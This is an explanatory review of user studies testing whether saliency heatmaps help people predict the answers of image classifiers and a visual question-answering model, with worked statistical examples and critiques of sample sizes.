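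Converting this to percentage points requires the spread of the workers' scores, which the papers show only as error bars in a chart. If each of the 50 test photos were a separate guess with a 51% chance of success, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of √(0.51 × 0.49/50), or about 7 points. Workers also differ in skill and the seven questions differ in difficulty, which widens the spread, so 10 points is a plausible round figure.

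On that assumption, the study could reliably detect only a benefit of 11 points or more. If a heatmap added 5 points, comparing 14 workers with 14 others would find a significant difference only about one time in four. Detecting that benefit 80% of the time would require 64 workers in each group. Combining the three explanation groups would compare 42 workers with 14 and lower the detectable effect to about 0.9 standard deviations, but combining them makes sense only if the three explanations work equally well. Comparing workers who had the same question would be more sensitive because it would remove differences in question difficulty, but neither paper reports this comparison.

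Chandrasekaran and colleagues support their conclusion by noting that the groups' 95% confidence intervals overlap substantially. Overlap is a poor test of whether two averages differ. Suppose one group averages 50% and another 58%, each with a standard error of 2.5 points. Their 95% intervals, 45.1% to 54.9% and 53.1% to 62.9%, overlap. But the standard error of the difference is 2.5 × √2, or about 3.5 points, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 15 points. This interval excludes zero, so the difference is significant despite the overlap.

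Heavier overlap, such as the papers describe, usually accompanies a non-significant difference, but it does not show that the groups are equal. Showing that would require a confidence interval for the difference that is narrow and close to zero. With 14 workers per group and a standard deviation of 10 points, the interval would extend nearly 8 points either side of the observed difference. Even if the two groups had scored the same, the data would be compatible with a true benefit of 7 points.

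The 2018 paper does not settle the matter, because it is best read as an extension of the 2017 experiment and not as a second, independent test. Its scores with and without feedback match those of the preprint to the hundredth of a point, so they almost certainly come from the same 14 workers per group. The groups do not seem to have been larger elsewhere in the paper, which mentions 280 workers in total but does not state how many were in each group. That total would fill exactly 20 groups of 14. If the team tested all three explanations in all three arrangements, as well as the groups with no explanation, there were 22 groups, 11 for each task, with an average of just under 13 workers.

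The study provides strong evidence that heatmaps help far less than practice in knowledge prediction. A benefit of 30 points would have been obvious even in groups of 14, whether or not the workers had feedback. The same conclusion is reasonable but less certain for failure prediction, where practice added 13 points. Heatmaps could still add 5 points in either task. This is less likely in knowledge prediction, where scores were slightly lower with explanations, but those scores come from the same small groups and are also weak evidence.

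### From predicting the model to working with it

Neither paper tested people and the model as a team. The workers looked at everyday photos and could usually see the right answer themselves, so they did not need the model. Chandrasekaran and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest tasks where someone would need it, such as identifying a bird's species or searching hours of surveillance video. A person who knew that the model tends to fail when the bird is partly hidden or badly lit would know when to distrust its answer, even if they could not name the bird.

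Their claim about teamwork is accordingly modest, a "preliminary hypothesis" that the explanations "may not yet help performance of human-AI teams in a goal-driven setting". The preprint attributed this to the explanations not yet helping people predict the model. The 2018 wording omits that reason, which depends on an untested assumption that explanations must help people predict the model in order to help the team. A heatmap that does not help someone guess the model's answer might still help them once they see the answer, for example by showing that the model based it on the wrong bird.

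By the time the team presented the preprint at a 2017 workshop, they were already working on a guessing game to test people and models together. Chandrasekaran took a more hopeful view of explanations in his doctoral thesis, *Towards natural human-AI interactions in vision and language* (2019), which presents evidence suggesting that lay people can collaborate more effectively with a neural network on a goal-driven task when they have access to its explanations.

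## When heatmaps help people predict an image classifier

Heatmaps have helped people predict some image classifiers, although they did not measurably help people predict Vicki. An image classifier picks a label for a photo, such as "husky" or "wolf", instead of answering a question about it. The clearest success involved a classifier that used the background to tell huskies from wolves. People who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted its answers far better than people who had not.

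In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) had online workers predict the answers of this classifier and two others. They recruited 1,150 workers and analysed the results of the 723 who passed a practice round, a quiz on the instructions and an attention check. Each classifier had eight groups of about 30 workers. In each of three sessions, workers studied five photos with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new photos.

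One group saw only the photos and answers. Six other groups also saw saliency maps during training, with a different method for each group. The last group saw maps that didn't depend on the classifier and highlighted whatever stands out to the eye in a photo. Nobody saw a map during the test, so no map could reveal the answer.

The comparison group also learnt from examples, so the experiment measures what a map adds when people already have some familiarity with the model. The training was lighter than in the Vicki experiment. Workers saw 15 examples instead of 50, and they were shown each answer without having to guess it first.

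### The Utility score

Colin's team divided the accuracy of workers who had trained with maps by the accuracy of workers who had trained without them:

Utility = accuracy with maps / accuracy without maps

A score of 1 means the maps made no difference. The team calculated this ratio after each of the three sessions and combined the results. For Grad-CAM and the husky classifier, the combined score is the average, (1.39 + 1.29 + 1.34)/3 = 1.34.

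| Huskies and wolves | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 55.7% | 66.2% | 62.9% |
| Examples with Grad-CAM | 77.6% | 85.7% | 84.1% |
| Ratio | 1.39 | 1.29 | 1.34 |

Utility scores from different tests are less comparable than they look, because the highest possible ratio depends on how well workers predict without maps. If they already score 80% without maps, even perfect predictions with maps give a Utility of only 1.25. On the leaf test described below, workers without maps did so well that the highest possible Utility was about 1.33, so Grad-CAM could not have matched its score on the husky test, however useful its maps were.

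### Huskies, leaves and foxes

An asterisk in the table marks a score significantly better than examples alone.

| Method | How it finds important regions | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | Covers one patch at a time and records the change in score | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
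| SmoothGrad | Averages gradients over noisy copies of the photo | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | Adds up gradients between a blank image and the photo | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain gradients | Measures how much a small change to each pixel affects the score | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Unrelated map | Highlights what stands out to the eye | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

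For the husky test, Colin and colleagues trained Inception v1, a network from 2014, on photos chosen to make it rely on backgrounds such as snow or grass. Half of the network's answers they showed workers were wrong, so a worker who named the animal every time would score 50%. Workers who saw only examples scored 62.9% in the last session, 21 points below the Grad-CAM group.

The second classifier sorted leaves into two plant families. The team chose families that people could not tell apart by shape, so the classifier had to use details such as the veins or the edge of the leaf. Plain gradients, one of the two weakest methods for huskies, tied for the best score here. The team suggests that Grad-CAM and Occlusion are too coarse to show such details, whereas plain gradients turn a large region like a snowy background into scattered specks.

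That explanation is plausible, but the leaf scores are weak evidence for ranking the methods. Integrated Gradients (1.11) and Grad-CAM (1.10) scored practically the same, but only Integrated Gradients was significantly better than examples alone. By the formula used for the Vicki study, a comparison between groups of 30 can reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, and the correction for comparing many groups makes the test stricter. A moderate benefit could easily have failed to reach significance.

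The leaf maps may also have mainly sped up learning. Grad-CAM's lead over examples alone was 11.8 points in the first session, 6.7 in the second and 3.8 in the third. Every other method's lead was also smaller at the end than at the start. With huskies, Grad-CAM's lead stayed around 20 points. These figures are rough because each session had only seven test photos, but they fit the idea that people can learn some of a classifier's habits from examples alone and need more help with others.

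For the third test, the team used ResNet-50 (2015) and two animals it often confused, the kit fox and the red fox. Again, half of the answers were wrong. No method beat examples alone, and the differences between groups were not significant, so Grad-CAM's 0.90 is not good evidence that it did harm. Workers without maps did not measurably improve either, scoring 58.8% in both the first and last sessions.

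Colin's team included the unrelated maps to check whether the husky improvement came just from having an extra picture beside each photo, which might make people look harder whatever it shows. If so, the unrelated maps should have helped too, but workers who saw them scored slightly below those with examples alone. The team concludes that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The data don't fully support this, because the drop was small, the paper reports no significance test for it, and the unrelated maps scored slightly above 1 on leaves.

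### Faithful maps and useful maps

Developers usually compare saliency methods without involving people. One common measure, deletion, is a variant of the covering test. It counts a map as faithful if the classifier's score falls steeply when the map's brightest pixels are removed from the image. Colin and colleagues found that deletion scores were only weakly related to Utility and that the relationship was, if anything, negative. Two other faithfulness measures were no better at indicating which maps would help people.

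The comparison covered only six methods and three tests, and the maps gave no benefit in one of those tests, so it does not establish that faithfulness makes maps less useful. It does mean that a developer can't rely on a deletion score in place of a user study. The team points out that a complete list of a network's parameters would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it. They also measured how complicated each map looked by how well its image file compressed. The simplest maps were the most useful in the husky test, but the leaf results were inconclusive.

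The team's preferred explanation for the fox result is that the important regions look alike in both species. A map that highlights the ears doesn't show whether the classifier responds to their width or their points. The team cut out the patches that each method ranked highest and used a standard measure of visual similarity to compare them between the two classes. For Grad-CAM, the similarity was 0.24 for huskies and wolves, 0.31 for leaves and 0.38 for foxes, which matches the order of its Utility scores.

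Integrated Gradients on leaves is an exception to this pattern. Its similarity was 0.411, higher than any method had on foxes, but it still significantly improved predictions. Similarity may be part of the explanation, but there is no clear level above which maps stop helping.

### A small gain with cats and horses

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested a classifier that nobody had biased on purpose. They adapted VGG-16 to recognise 20 kinds of object and asked 64 people with a technical background whether the model would report a cat, or a horse, in each of 14 new photos. With each photo, participants saw 12 similar examples. The model had correctly found the animal in six of these, missed it in three and reported an animal that wasn't there in three.

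Half of the participants also saw a saliency map for each example, though never for the photo they were asked about. The team made the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the model's score back through the network, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share of it. Independently of whether they saw maps, half of the participants saw the model's ten highest scores for each example.

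Participants who saw the maps correctly predicted 60.7% of the outcomes, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't (p = 0.045). Seeing the model's scores made no significant difference. The reported spread implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0 to 11 points for the benefit of maps, so the true effect could be negligible or quite useful. The Vicki study would usually have missed a benefit of 5.6 points.

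Both groups scored below the 71% that a participant would have scored by always answering "yes", since the model reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photos, six times correctly and four times wrongly. Participants expected the model to be right 67.3% of the time, but it was right only 42.9% of the time. They correctly predicted its answer 79.4% of the time on photos where it correctly found the animal, 46.9% on its false alarms and 36.7% on its misses.

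The paper's conclusion gives slightly higher scores on the model's errors, 49.2% for false alarms and 43.8% for misses, apparently for participants with maps. If so, participants without maps must have scored about 45% and 30%, and both groups about 79% on the photos the model got right. The maps would then have helped only on the model's errors, mostly on its misses. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution against firm conclusions about particular kinds of photo, because they did not fully balance the order of the tasks and included no photos in which the model correctly reported nothing.

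The maps improved people's predictions only a little, but they had a larger effect on what people noticed. Before each prediction, participants listed features they thought the model used. With maps, 83.9% of the features they named were ones a map can point to, such as legs or a tail, compared with 54.6% without maps. Participants without maps mentioned the background and colours more often.

### Maps that made guesses worse

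Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, found that maps made people less accurate at identifying a classifier's wrong label. They showed 150 online workers photos that the classifier had mislabelled, along with the correct label, and asked them to pick the wrong label it had given from five options. The other four options were drawn at random. Some workers also saw five maps for each photo: one from Grad-CAM, one from SmoothGrad and three masks that left only the most important 20%, 40% or 50% of the photo visible. The classifier was right on 78.67% of images from ImageNet, a large photo collection with 1,000 labels.

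In the first experiment, workers were right 81% of the time without maps and 73% with them. The two conditions used different photos and many workers took part in both, so Shen and Huang repeated the test with the same 200 photos in both conditions and separate workers. Accuracy was again lower with maps, at 63% compared with 73% without them. They had also sorted the photos by the likely cause of the classifier's error, and the second experiment's results for each cause are below.

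| Likely cause of the error | Photos | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong label looks similar | 112 | 84% | 66% |
| The setting usually goes with the wrong label | 18 | 59% | 41% |
| Part of the object looks like something else | 44 | 52% | 57% |
| The model labelled another object in the photo | 20 | 71% | 74% |

Only the two drops were statistically significant. The first may have more to do with the test than with the maps. With four random alternatives, a worker can often find the wrong label by choosing the option that most resembles the photo, which requires no knowledge of the model. Five extra pictures, some with half or more of the photo blacked out, could easily distract from that comparison. Shen and Huang acknowledge that showing all the maps together may have made each less useful.

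The second drop is harder to reconcile with the husky result, because in both cases the classifier relied on the setting. In one of Shen and Huang's examples, the classifier answered "shower curtain" for a bathroom without a curtain. Colin's workers saw the same shortcut repeatedly and had only two answers to choose from, so they soon learned what a bright patch over the snow meant. Shen and Huang's workers had no training examples, and a bright patch in one bathroom could fit several labels. Heatmaps may therefore help people find a rule that recurs across many photos without helping them explain a single error. This is an inference from two quite different experiments, and the second used 18 photos.

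### What 68 studies have in common

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) collected 68 user studies of saliency maps, more than half of which used Grad-CAM. Forty-seven of the 68 studies compared maps with no explanation. Of those 47, 55.3% found that maps improved performance, 70.2% found no effect and 29.8% found that maps worsened it. The percentages add up to more than 100% because one study can have several outcomes.

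Müller warns against reading much into these percentages, because they record only that an outcome occurred somewhere in a study. If maps helped overall but did harm in one condition, the study counts as both a benefit and a harm. The percentages therefore don't give the size of the effect or the chance that a new map will help. Many of the individual results are also uncertain, because Müller accepted studies of any quality and only 52.9% of the 68 studies reported statistical analyses of people's performance.

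Müller's comparison of tasks is more useful. Of the studies in which people predicted the model's answer, none found a consistent benefit, and most found that the effect depended on factors such as the method or whether the model was right. When people predicted the model's accuracy, two studies found that maps helped, two found that they didn't, and one found that they helped only when the model was wrong. Benefits were rarer in studies where people classified images themselves.

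Maps were most reliable for detecting bias, where the model uses something it shouldn't. They consistently failed to help people understand why a model misclassifies images, as with the foxes and with Shen and Huang's photos. Müller argues that maps help when knowing which part of the image the model used is enough to work out what it is doing. That is enough for a husky classifier that relies on snow, but not for a classifier that confuses two foxes by their faces.

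This fits the evidence well, partly because Müller derived her categories from the same studies they explain. It still needs new experiments designed to test it. The evidence is also less varied than you might expect from the number of studies, because the fox result comes from Colin's team and from a 2023 study by Fel and colleagues, and the two teams share several researchers.

### Finding a classifier's bias

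The husky test comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's "*Why Should I Trust You?*" (2016). According to Alqaraawi and colleagues, Ribeiro's team trained a classifier on wolves in snow and huskies without snow, then asked people whether they trusted it before and after seeing explanations of its predictions. Trust fell, as it should have. But the same people judged the same predictions twice, so seeing them again could explain part of the fall, and the experiment measured only trust. Colin's experiment avoided both problems by using separate groups and measuring people's predictions of the classifier's answers.

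In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) and a 2022 follow-up, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked whether participants would recommend a classifier for sale. According to Müller, people who saw saliency maps were less likely to recommend a biased classifier and more likely to recommend one that worked properly. But they did not reject the biased classifier completely, and the researchers concluded that the maps were of limited value.

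Whether maps helped also depended on the kind of fault. They helped people judge a classifier that relied on a misleading background, but not one that was trained with wrong labels, had its learned weights reset, or was given images unlike its training data. In those cases, participants tended to ignore the maps and judge by the predicted labels. This is sensible, because a wrong prediction is easy to see and a map has no obvious way to show that the training labels were bad.

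Saliency maps can be hard to interpret even when a bias has a clear location in the image. In a 2018 experiment by Kim and colleagues, some classifiers relied on captions printed on the images, and participants could not always tell from the maps whether the model was using the caption or the picture. Developers may also draw conclusions too quickly. Balayn and colleagues (2022) found that some experts using maps to look for faults stopped searching once a few examples seemed to confirm a problem. Heatmaps are useful for noticing possible faults, but people still have to check enough images to know how often each fault occurs.

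### User studies from 2025 and 2026

These prediction experiments all used convolutional networks that are now old, and recent user studies have mostly measured other things. In *ConEx* (2026), for example, 58 participants matched a highlighted part of a photo with one of five candidate concepts. This tests whether people recognise what an explanation shows, but not whether they can predict the classifier's answers.

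*VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It used the Utility score with 465 participants. Its method identifies the internal features that decide a classifier's answer and uses Grad-CAM to find the region of the photo that may activate each one. It then blurs the region and accepts it only if the feature switches off. People see the accepted regions across several images so they can recognise a recurring pattern, such as a type of background.

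For huskies and wolves and for otters and beavers, participants trained with these explanations predicted the classifier's answers significantly better than those trained with ACE or CRAFT, two earlier methods that also identify recurring visual patterns. ACE scored 1.01 and 0.96 on these tests, so showing patterns instead of plain heatmaps was not enough by itself. For kit foxes and red foxes, the new method's advantage was not significant, and no method scored above the group shown only examples.

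The fox result supports the earlier failure less strongly than it appears to, because Geng's participants had far less room for improvement. They scored between 84% and 89% on foxes without any explanation, compared with about 60% in Colin's experiment. A new finding from the husky test was that unhelpful explanations initially went with lower scores. The control group, which received them, scored 55.3% in the first session, ten points below participants who had examples alone, but had caught up by the third.

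*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses forward simulation to test how accurate a heatmap has to be. Participants learn from heatmaps that overlap with the truly relevant region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, then predict the classifier's answers on new cases without heatmaps. The researchers could set the overlap exactly because they used time-series charts and a simulated classifier, but this limits what we can conclude about photos and real networks.

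Neither this experiment nor the one by Geng and colleagues included a group that learnt from ordinary Grad-CAM maps of photos, so the strongest evidence that such maps help people predict a model's answers still comes from testing about 30 workers per group on a husky classifier built on a 2014 network.

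## Why a heatmap can add nothing for someone who knows the model

Heatmaps helped people predict a husky classifier that relied on snow, but they made no measurable difference when people predicted Vicki's answers. One possible reason is that someone who already knows how a model tends to answer would make the same guess with or without the map. People may also misread the maps, either because they see patterns that aren't there or because they assume the model sees the photo as they do, or the maps themselves may be poor. Each explanation has some evidence, but none accounts for every result.

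### When the map doesn't change the best guess

Suppose that someone makes the best possible use of everything she knows about a model. Without a map, she picks the answer that is most likely given the photo and her experience. A map can improve her score only if it sometimes makes her pick a different answer. With a for the model's answer and m for the map, her gain in accuracy is

gain = Σₘ P(m | photo, experience) × maxₐ P(a | photo, experience, m) − maxₐ P(a | photo, experience)

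The gain from a heatmap is the viewer's chance of predicting the model's answer correctly with the map, averaged over the maps she might see, minus her chance without it. The gain can't be negative, because she can always ignore the map.

In a hypothetical case, a model answers "no" to "Is it raining?" for 90 of 100 photos, and nothing in the photos themselves helps predict its answer. The heatmap highlights the sky for 80% of the "yes" answers and 30% of the "no" answers.

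| | Model answers "yes" | Model answers "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map on the sky | 8 | 27 | 35 |
| Map elsewhere | 2 | 63 | 65 |

A sky map raises the chance of "yes" from 10% to 8/35, or 23%. "No" is still the better guess, so an experienced user guesses "no" every time. She scores 90% with or without the map, even though the map contains information about the answer.

A newcomer who assumes both answers are equally likely would score 50% by guessing. If she guesses "yes" after a sky map and "no" after any other, she is right on 8 + 63 = 71 of the 100 photos. An experienced user who followed the same rule would fall from 90% to 71%.

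The model answers "no" nine times as often as "yes", so a sky map would have to be more than nine times as common with "yes" answers as with "no" answers to change the experienced user's guess. Here it is only 2.7 times as common (80% against 30%). If the map fell on the sky for just 5% of the "no" answers, she should guess "yes" whenever she saw a sky map, and she would score 93.5%, only 3.5 points more than without the map.

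A map with no effect on accuracy can still be useful if some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose people lose five points for missing a "yes" and one point for a false alarm. Someone who always guessed "no" would miss ten "yes" answers over the 100 photos and lose 50 points. Someone who followed the map would lose 37, from 27 false alarms and two misses.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply this reasoning to any decision whose results can be scored. They prove that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has the model's input and answer, because the explanation depends only on those two things. People in a forward simulation test don't have the answer, so a map made for that answer can still reveal it. But the map can add less for people who are better at working out the answer from the photo alone.

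Guo and colleagues also propose a way to measure what an explanation adds to the information people already use. They compare how well an ideal decision-maker would do given only people's unaided decisions with how well it would do given the explanation too. They applied this measure to two earlier studies of text. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighted words contained information that people weren't using, and showing people these highlights raised their accuracy by 10 points. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Most of the explanations added almost nothing to people's own judgement, and accuracy changed by no more than 2 points in either direction.

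Redundancy fits this contrast but can't be the whole story, because randomly highlighted words also raised accuracy in the hotel study, by 7 points.

### Why newcomers should have gained

Redundancy is a reasonable explanation for a question such as "Is it raining?", which Vicki nearly always answered with "no". It is less convincing for the experiment as a whole, because workers with feedback named Vicki's exact answer only about half the time, which left plenty of room for an informative map to improve their guesses. A neural network could predict Vicki's failures from the heatmaps, so the maps probably contained something useful, but the workers may already have known it. To find out, researchers could give a program the workers' predictions and check whether adding the heatmaps made it more accurate.

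Redundancy also can't explain why newcomers, who knew little about Vicki, didn't gain. In the rain example, a newcomer gains 21 points, but only because she knows that a heatmap highlighting the sky goes with "yes". If she assumes the reverse, she scores 29%. Without feedback, newcomers to Vicki had no way to learn such a link.

The map may therefore have shown experienced workers nothing new, and newcomers may not have been able to interpret it. This would explain why neither group gained anything from it, but it is a guess that the Vicki experiment did not test.

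The formula applies to a map that someone sees while predicting. Participants who studied the husky classifier saw maps only during training, when a map can help in another way, by drawing attention to a rule that they later apply without it. With unlimited examples and patience, they might have found the same rule unaided, but they had 15 examples.

### Seeing patterns that aren't there

Chandrasekaran and colleagues used the word "overfit" for their own tendency to see false patterns in Vicki's explanations. Overfitting means learning accidental features of the examples that don't carry over to new cases.

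A rough calculation shows how easily someone could mistake a chance pattern in the heatmaps for a sign of "yes". In the rain example, someone who trains on 50 photos sees about five "yes" answers. Suppose she looks at ten features of the heatmaps, such as whether the brightest patch is on the left, and each feature occurs in half of the maps, independently of the others and of the model's answer. The chance that all five "yes" maps have a given feature, or all lack it, is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 16. The chance that this happens for at least one of the ten features is 1 − (15/16)¹⁰, or 48%. She could catch the mistake by checking the "no" maps, since about half of them will share the pattern.

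In their preprint, Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest that workers who saw explanations did slightly worse in knowledge prediction because they overfit. Their only evidence is their own impression and a drop that may be due to chance. Overfitting also can't explain the newcomers' results, because they had no examples of Vicki's answers to overfit to.

Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) provide better evidence in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*. They asked people with experience in machine learning to predict whether blurring part of a photo would change the answer of a model that detects buses and trains. If the model had found no bus or train in the original photo, blurring didn't change its answer. Five of the six participants without heatmaps mentioned this pattern when they described the model, but only three of the 24 who saw maps from Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad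 did. One participant with Grad-CAM maps wrote that the problem was vehicles "at an angle that's outside of a 45 degree view".

Chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large (p ≈ 0.002 by Fisher's exact test). But this is one of several comparisons the team could have made from the written answers, and the participants with maps didn't score lower on the task. The maps may have distracted people from a simple rule without making their predictions worse.

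Maps may also distract people from past examples. Across both tasks in Im and colleagues' study, seven of the 18 participants who saw maps only during training mentioned matching new photos to similar examples, compared with one of the 18 who also saw maps during the test. If the workers in the Vicki study reacted the same way, a heatmap could have reduced the benefit of their practice.

Newer research on tables of data shows in more detail how people go wrong. In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud as they predicted a classifier's answers from five attributes of each case, such as a wine's alcohol content and pH. In one version, bars showed how much each attribute supported the classifier's answer, with negative values set to zero, as in Grad-CAM. Some students looked up the values of the most important attributes and recalled similar cases. Others guessed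 which answer each attribute favoured and added up the bars. Still others ignored the values and learnt patterns in the bars alone, such as that a wine is "type 1" if vinegar taint matters more than alcohol. This is like studying a heatmap without looking at the photo, and it is unreliable because an attribute's importance depends on its value. Some students became confused, gave up on the bars and went back to the attributes.

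In another version, the bars also showed whether each attribute counted for or against an answer. Every student who saw these bars settled on adding them up. This suggests that people invent different rules partly because the explanation leaves out the direction of each effect. But it doesn't prove that showing direction helps them understand the classifier, because adding up the bars nearly gives them the answer.

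People also misread explanations from recent language models. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) tested whether people can tell which parts of a model's written reasoning depend on which others. The 80 participants chose the right answer 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. Even when a large majority agreed on an answer, it was right only 40% of the time, so a pattern that many people see in an explanation may not be there.

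### Reading the map through one's own eyes

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people start by expecting a model to give the answer they would give themselves. When they see a heatmap, they imagine what they would have highlighted to justify each possible answer, and they favour the answer whose imagined map looks most like the real one. The theory expresses this with Bayes' rule, where c is a possible answer:

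P(c | map, photo) ∝ P(map | c, photo) × P(c | photo)

The last term is what the person expects before seeing the map. The middle term depends on how similar the real map is to the one she would have drawn for c:

P(map | c, photo) ∝ exp[−λ(1 − similarity)]

Similarity runs from 0 to 1, and λ sets how strongly a mismatch counts against an answer. Suppose someone without a map thinks a classifier is 80% likely to label a photo "toaster" and 20% likely to label it "quill". The real map has a similarity of 0.3 to what she would highlight for a toaster and 0.8 to what she would highlight for a quill. If λ is 4, seeing the map multiplies her odds for "quill" by e², or about 7.4, which raises its probability from 20% to 65%.

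To test the theory, the team used 89 photos and the network ResNet-50 (2015), which had labelled 30 of them correctly and 59 wrongly. Participants saw two labels for each photo, one true and one wrong, and chose the one they thought the network had given. Forty-one participants saw only the photos and 46 also saw saliency maps. To find out what maps people would have drawn themselves, the team asked two further groups to mark the regions they thought mattered for the true label or for the wrong one.

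Without maps, participants expected the network to be right on 73% of trials, about twice as often as it was. With maps, they predicted its answer about 14 points more accurately on photos it got wrong and about 3 points less accurately on photos it got right. Accuracy rose by 8 points on average but fell on 33 of the 89 photos. The theory predicted how hard each photo would be for participants with maps (rank correlation 0.86).

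Part of that correlation comes from the starting expectations, which the team took from the participants without maps. In a stricter test, the formula predicted people's answers significantly better with the similarity term than without it. But a simpler theory could also pass this test, since perhaps any heatmap makes people more suspicious of the network, wherever the bright patches fall. None of the three alternative formulas that Yang and colleagues tested would detect this.

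When two thirds of the network's answers are wrong, being more suspicious of all its answers would be enough to raise people's scores. The same concern applies to an earlier experiment in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021), which had 631 participants and used the same network, again with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. Participants got no feedback on their predictions.

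Bayesian teaching chooses explanations by simulating the person who will receive them. The team built a simulated learner and looked for four example photos, two for each possible label, that made it likely to give the same answer as ResNet-50. They made saliency maps by the same principle, with pixels in place of whole photos. The table compares 76 participants who got no explanation with 66 who got both the chosen examples and the maps. The last column is a calculation of what the same participants would have scored if the network had been right on 90% of the photos.

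| | Network right | Network wrong | All photos in the experiment | If the network were right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 85.3% | 32.5% | 49.8% | 80.0% |
| Examples and maps | 78.9% | 44.0% | 55.0% | 75.4% |

The explanations helped people predict the network's answers in the experiment. Averaged over the network's successes and failures, the gain was only 2.5 points. If people responded the same way to a more accurate network, which is plausible when they get no feedback, the explanations would have lowered their scores for any network that was right more than about 64% of the time.

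Across all conditions, Yang and colleagues found that the maps caused the improvement on the network's errors but also reduced participants' accuracy when the network was right. Well-chosen examples helped people predict correct answers, mainly for unfamiliar categories, but did not help them spot errors. The Vicki experiment, where examples helped and maps didn't, used a different kind of example. Its workers saw how the model had answered other photos, while Yang's participants saw typical photos of a category, such as a barn or a flagpole, which reveal little about how the network behaves.

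The 2021 experiment also supports projection more directly. The more familiar people were with two categories, the more often they expected the network to tell them apart correctly, so they missed more of its errors. Maps weakened this link, which would be expected if they remind people that the network may classify a photo differently than a person would.

Projection could explain why heatmaps didn't help people who were new to Vicki. If a photo shows a dog and the map is brightest over the dog, the map seems to confirm "dog", even if the model answered "cat" because of the same region. Still, Yang's participants improved on errors without any feedback. Their task may have been easier because they had two labels to compare with the map, whereas people predicting Vicki's answers had to think of the possible answers themselves. If the question was about an umbrella that wasn't in the photo,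 people had no answer of their own to project, and there was no obvious region for the map to highlight.

The theory also applies less to people who have practised on 50 examples, because they no longer base their expectations only on themselves. General experience with AI may not have this effect. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) asked people to make economic choices, such as how much risk to take, and then to predict what GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, would choose on a user's behalf. In every problem, people's average prediction was closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. Individuals also tended to predict that it would choose what they had chosen. The researchers found no evidence that people with more experience of generative AI projected less or predicted better. People who use generative AI seldom guess its answer and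 then check it, as Vicki's workers did 50 times. The study did not involve images, but the researchers expect people to keep projecting their own preferences onto newer models, whatever those models choose.

### A map that gives the answer away

Poor maps may not be the main problem. In Müller's review of 68 studies, factors such as the method and the quality of the map had surprisingly little effect on people's performance. The husky results do offer some support for the idea that better maps would help, because some methods helped much more than others.

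Im and colleagues tested how much better maps could help by using an artificial "ideal" map, designed to reveal the right answer. They recruited 43 people with machine learning experience and excluded one who had misunderstood the instructions. The remaining 42 each did two tasks in one of seven conditions, with about six people per condition.

One task was to predict the effect of blurring. In the other, participants compared two models that were meant to detect buses and trains. The team had trained one correctly and the other on photos in which cars, vans and trucks were labelled "bus or train". After 32 training examples, participants answered 12 questions about which model was more likely to be right on a given photo and three about which one a company should use.

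For comparing models, the ideal map depended on each model's answer. If the model had reported a bus or train, the map highlighted a vehicle, or an arbitrary rectangle if the photo contained no vehicle. If the model had reported neither, the map highlighted some other object. When both models gave the same answer, the more confident one got the brighter map. Participants also saw the difference between the two maps, which always indicated the right choice. For blurring, the ideal map was less direct. It highlighted a vehicle or rectangle after a "yes" and showed randomly scattered bright spots after a "no", to suggest that no single region mattered.

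| Map | When participants saw it | Choosing the better model | Predicting the effect of blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| Grad-CAM | Training only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Grad-CAM | Training and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| SmoothGrad | Training only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad | Training and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Ideal map | Training only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Ideal map | Training and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

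No difference from the group without maps was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The closest to significance was a 19-point drop for people who saw SmoothGrad maps throughout the comparison of models (p = 0.010, threshold 0.0083).

The study was too small to show that the ideal map was useless. When people had it throughout, they scored 7.8 points higher on the comparison of models and 11.2 points higher on blurring. The published margins of error imply 95% intervals of about −5 to 21 points and −5 to 27 points, so the true benefit could be large. These intervals are probably too narrow, because their width matches a calculation that treats every answer as independent, even though the 90 answers about the models came from six people answering 15 questions each.

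Judging by their scores, people seem to have missed much of what the ideal map offered. Someone who knew how the team had made the map could have answered all 12 questions about individual photos. Guessing on the other three would bring the average score to 90%, compared with the 75.6% that participants achieved. Participants' comments also suggest that they missed much of it. One who saw the ideal map only during training thought that the better model looked for "long horizontal smears", and another who had it throughout wrote about "smooth lines".

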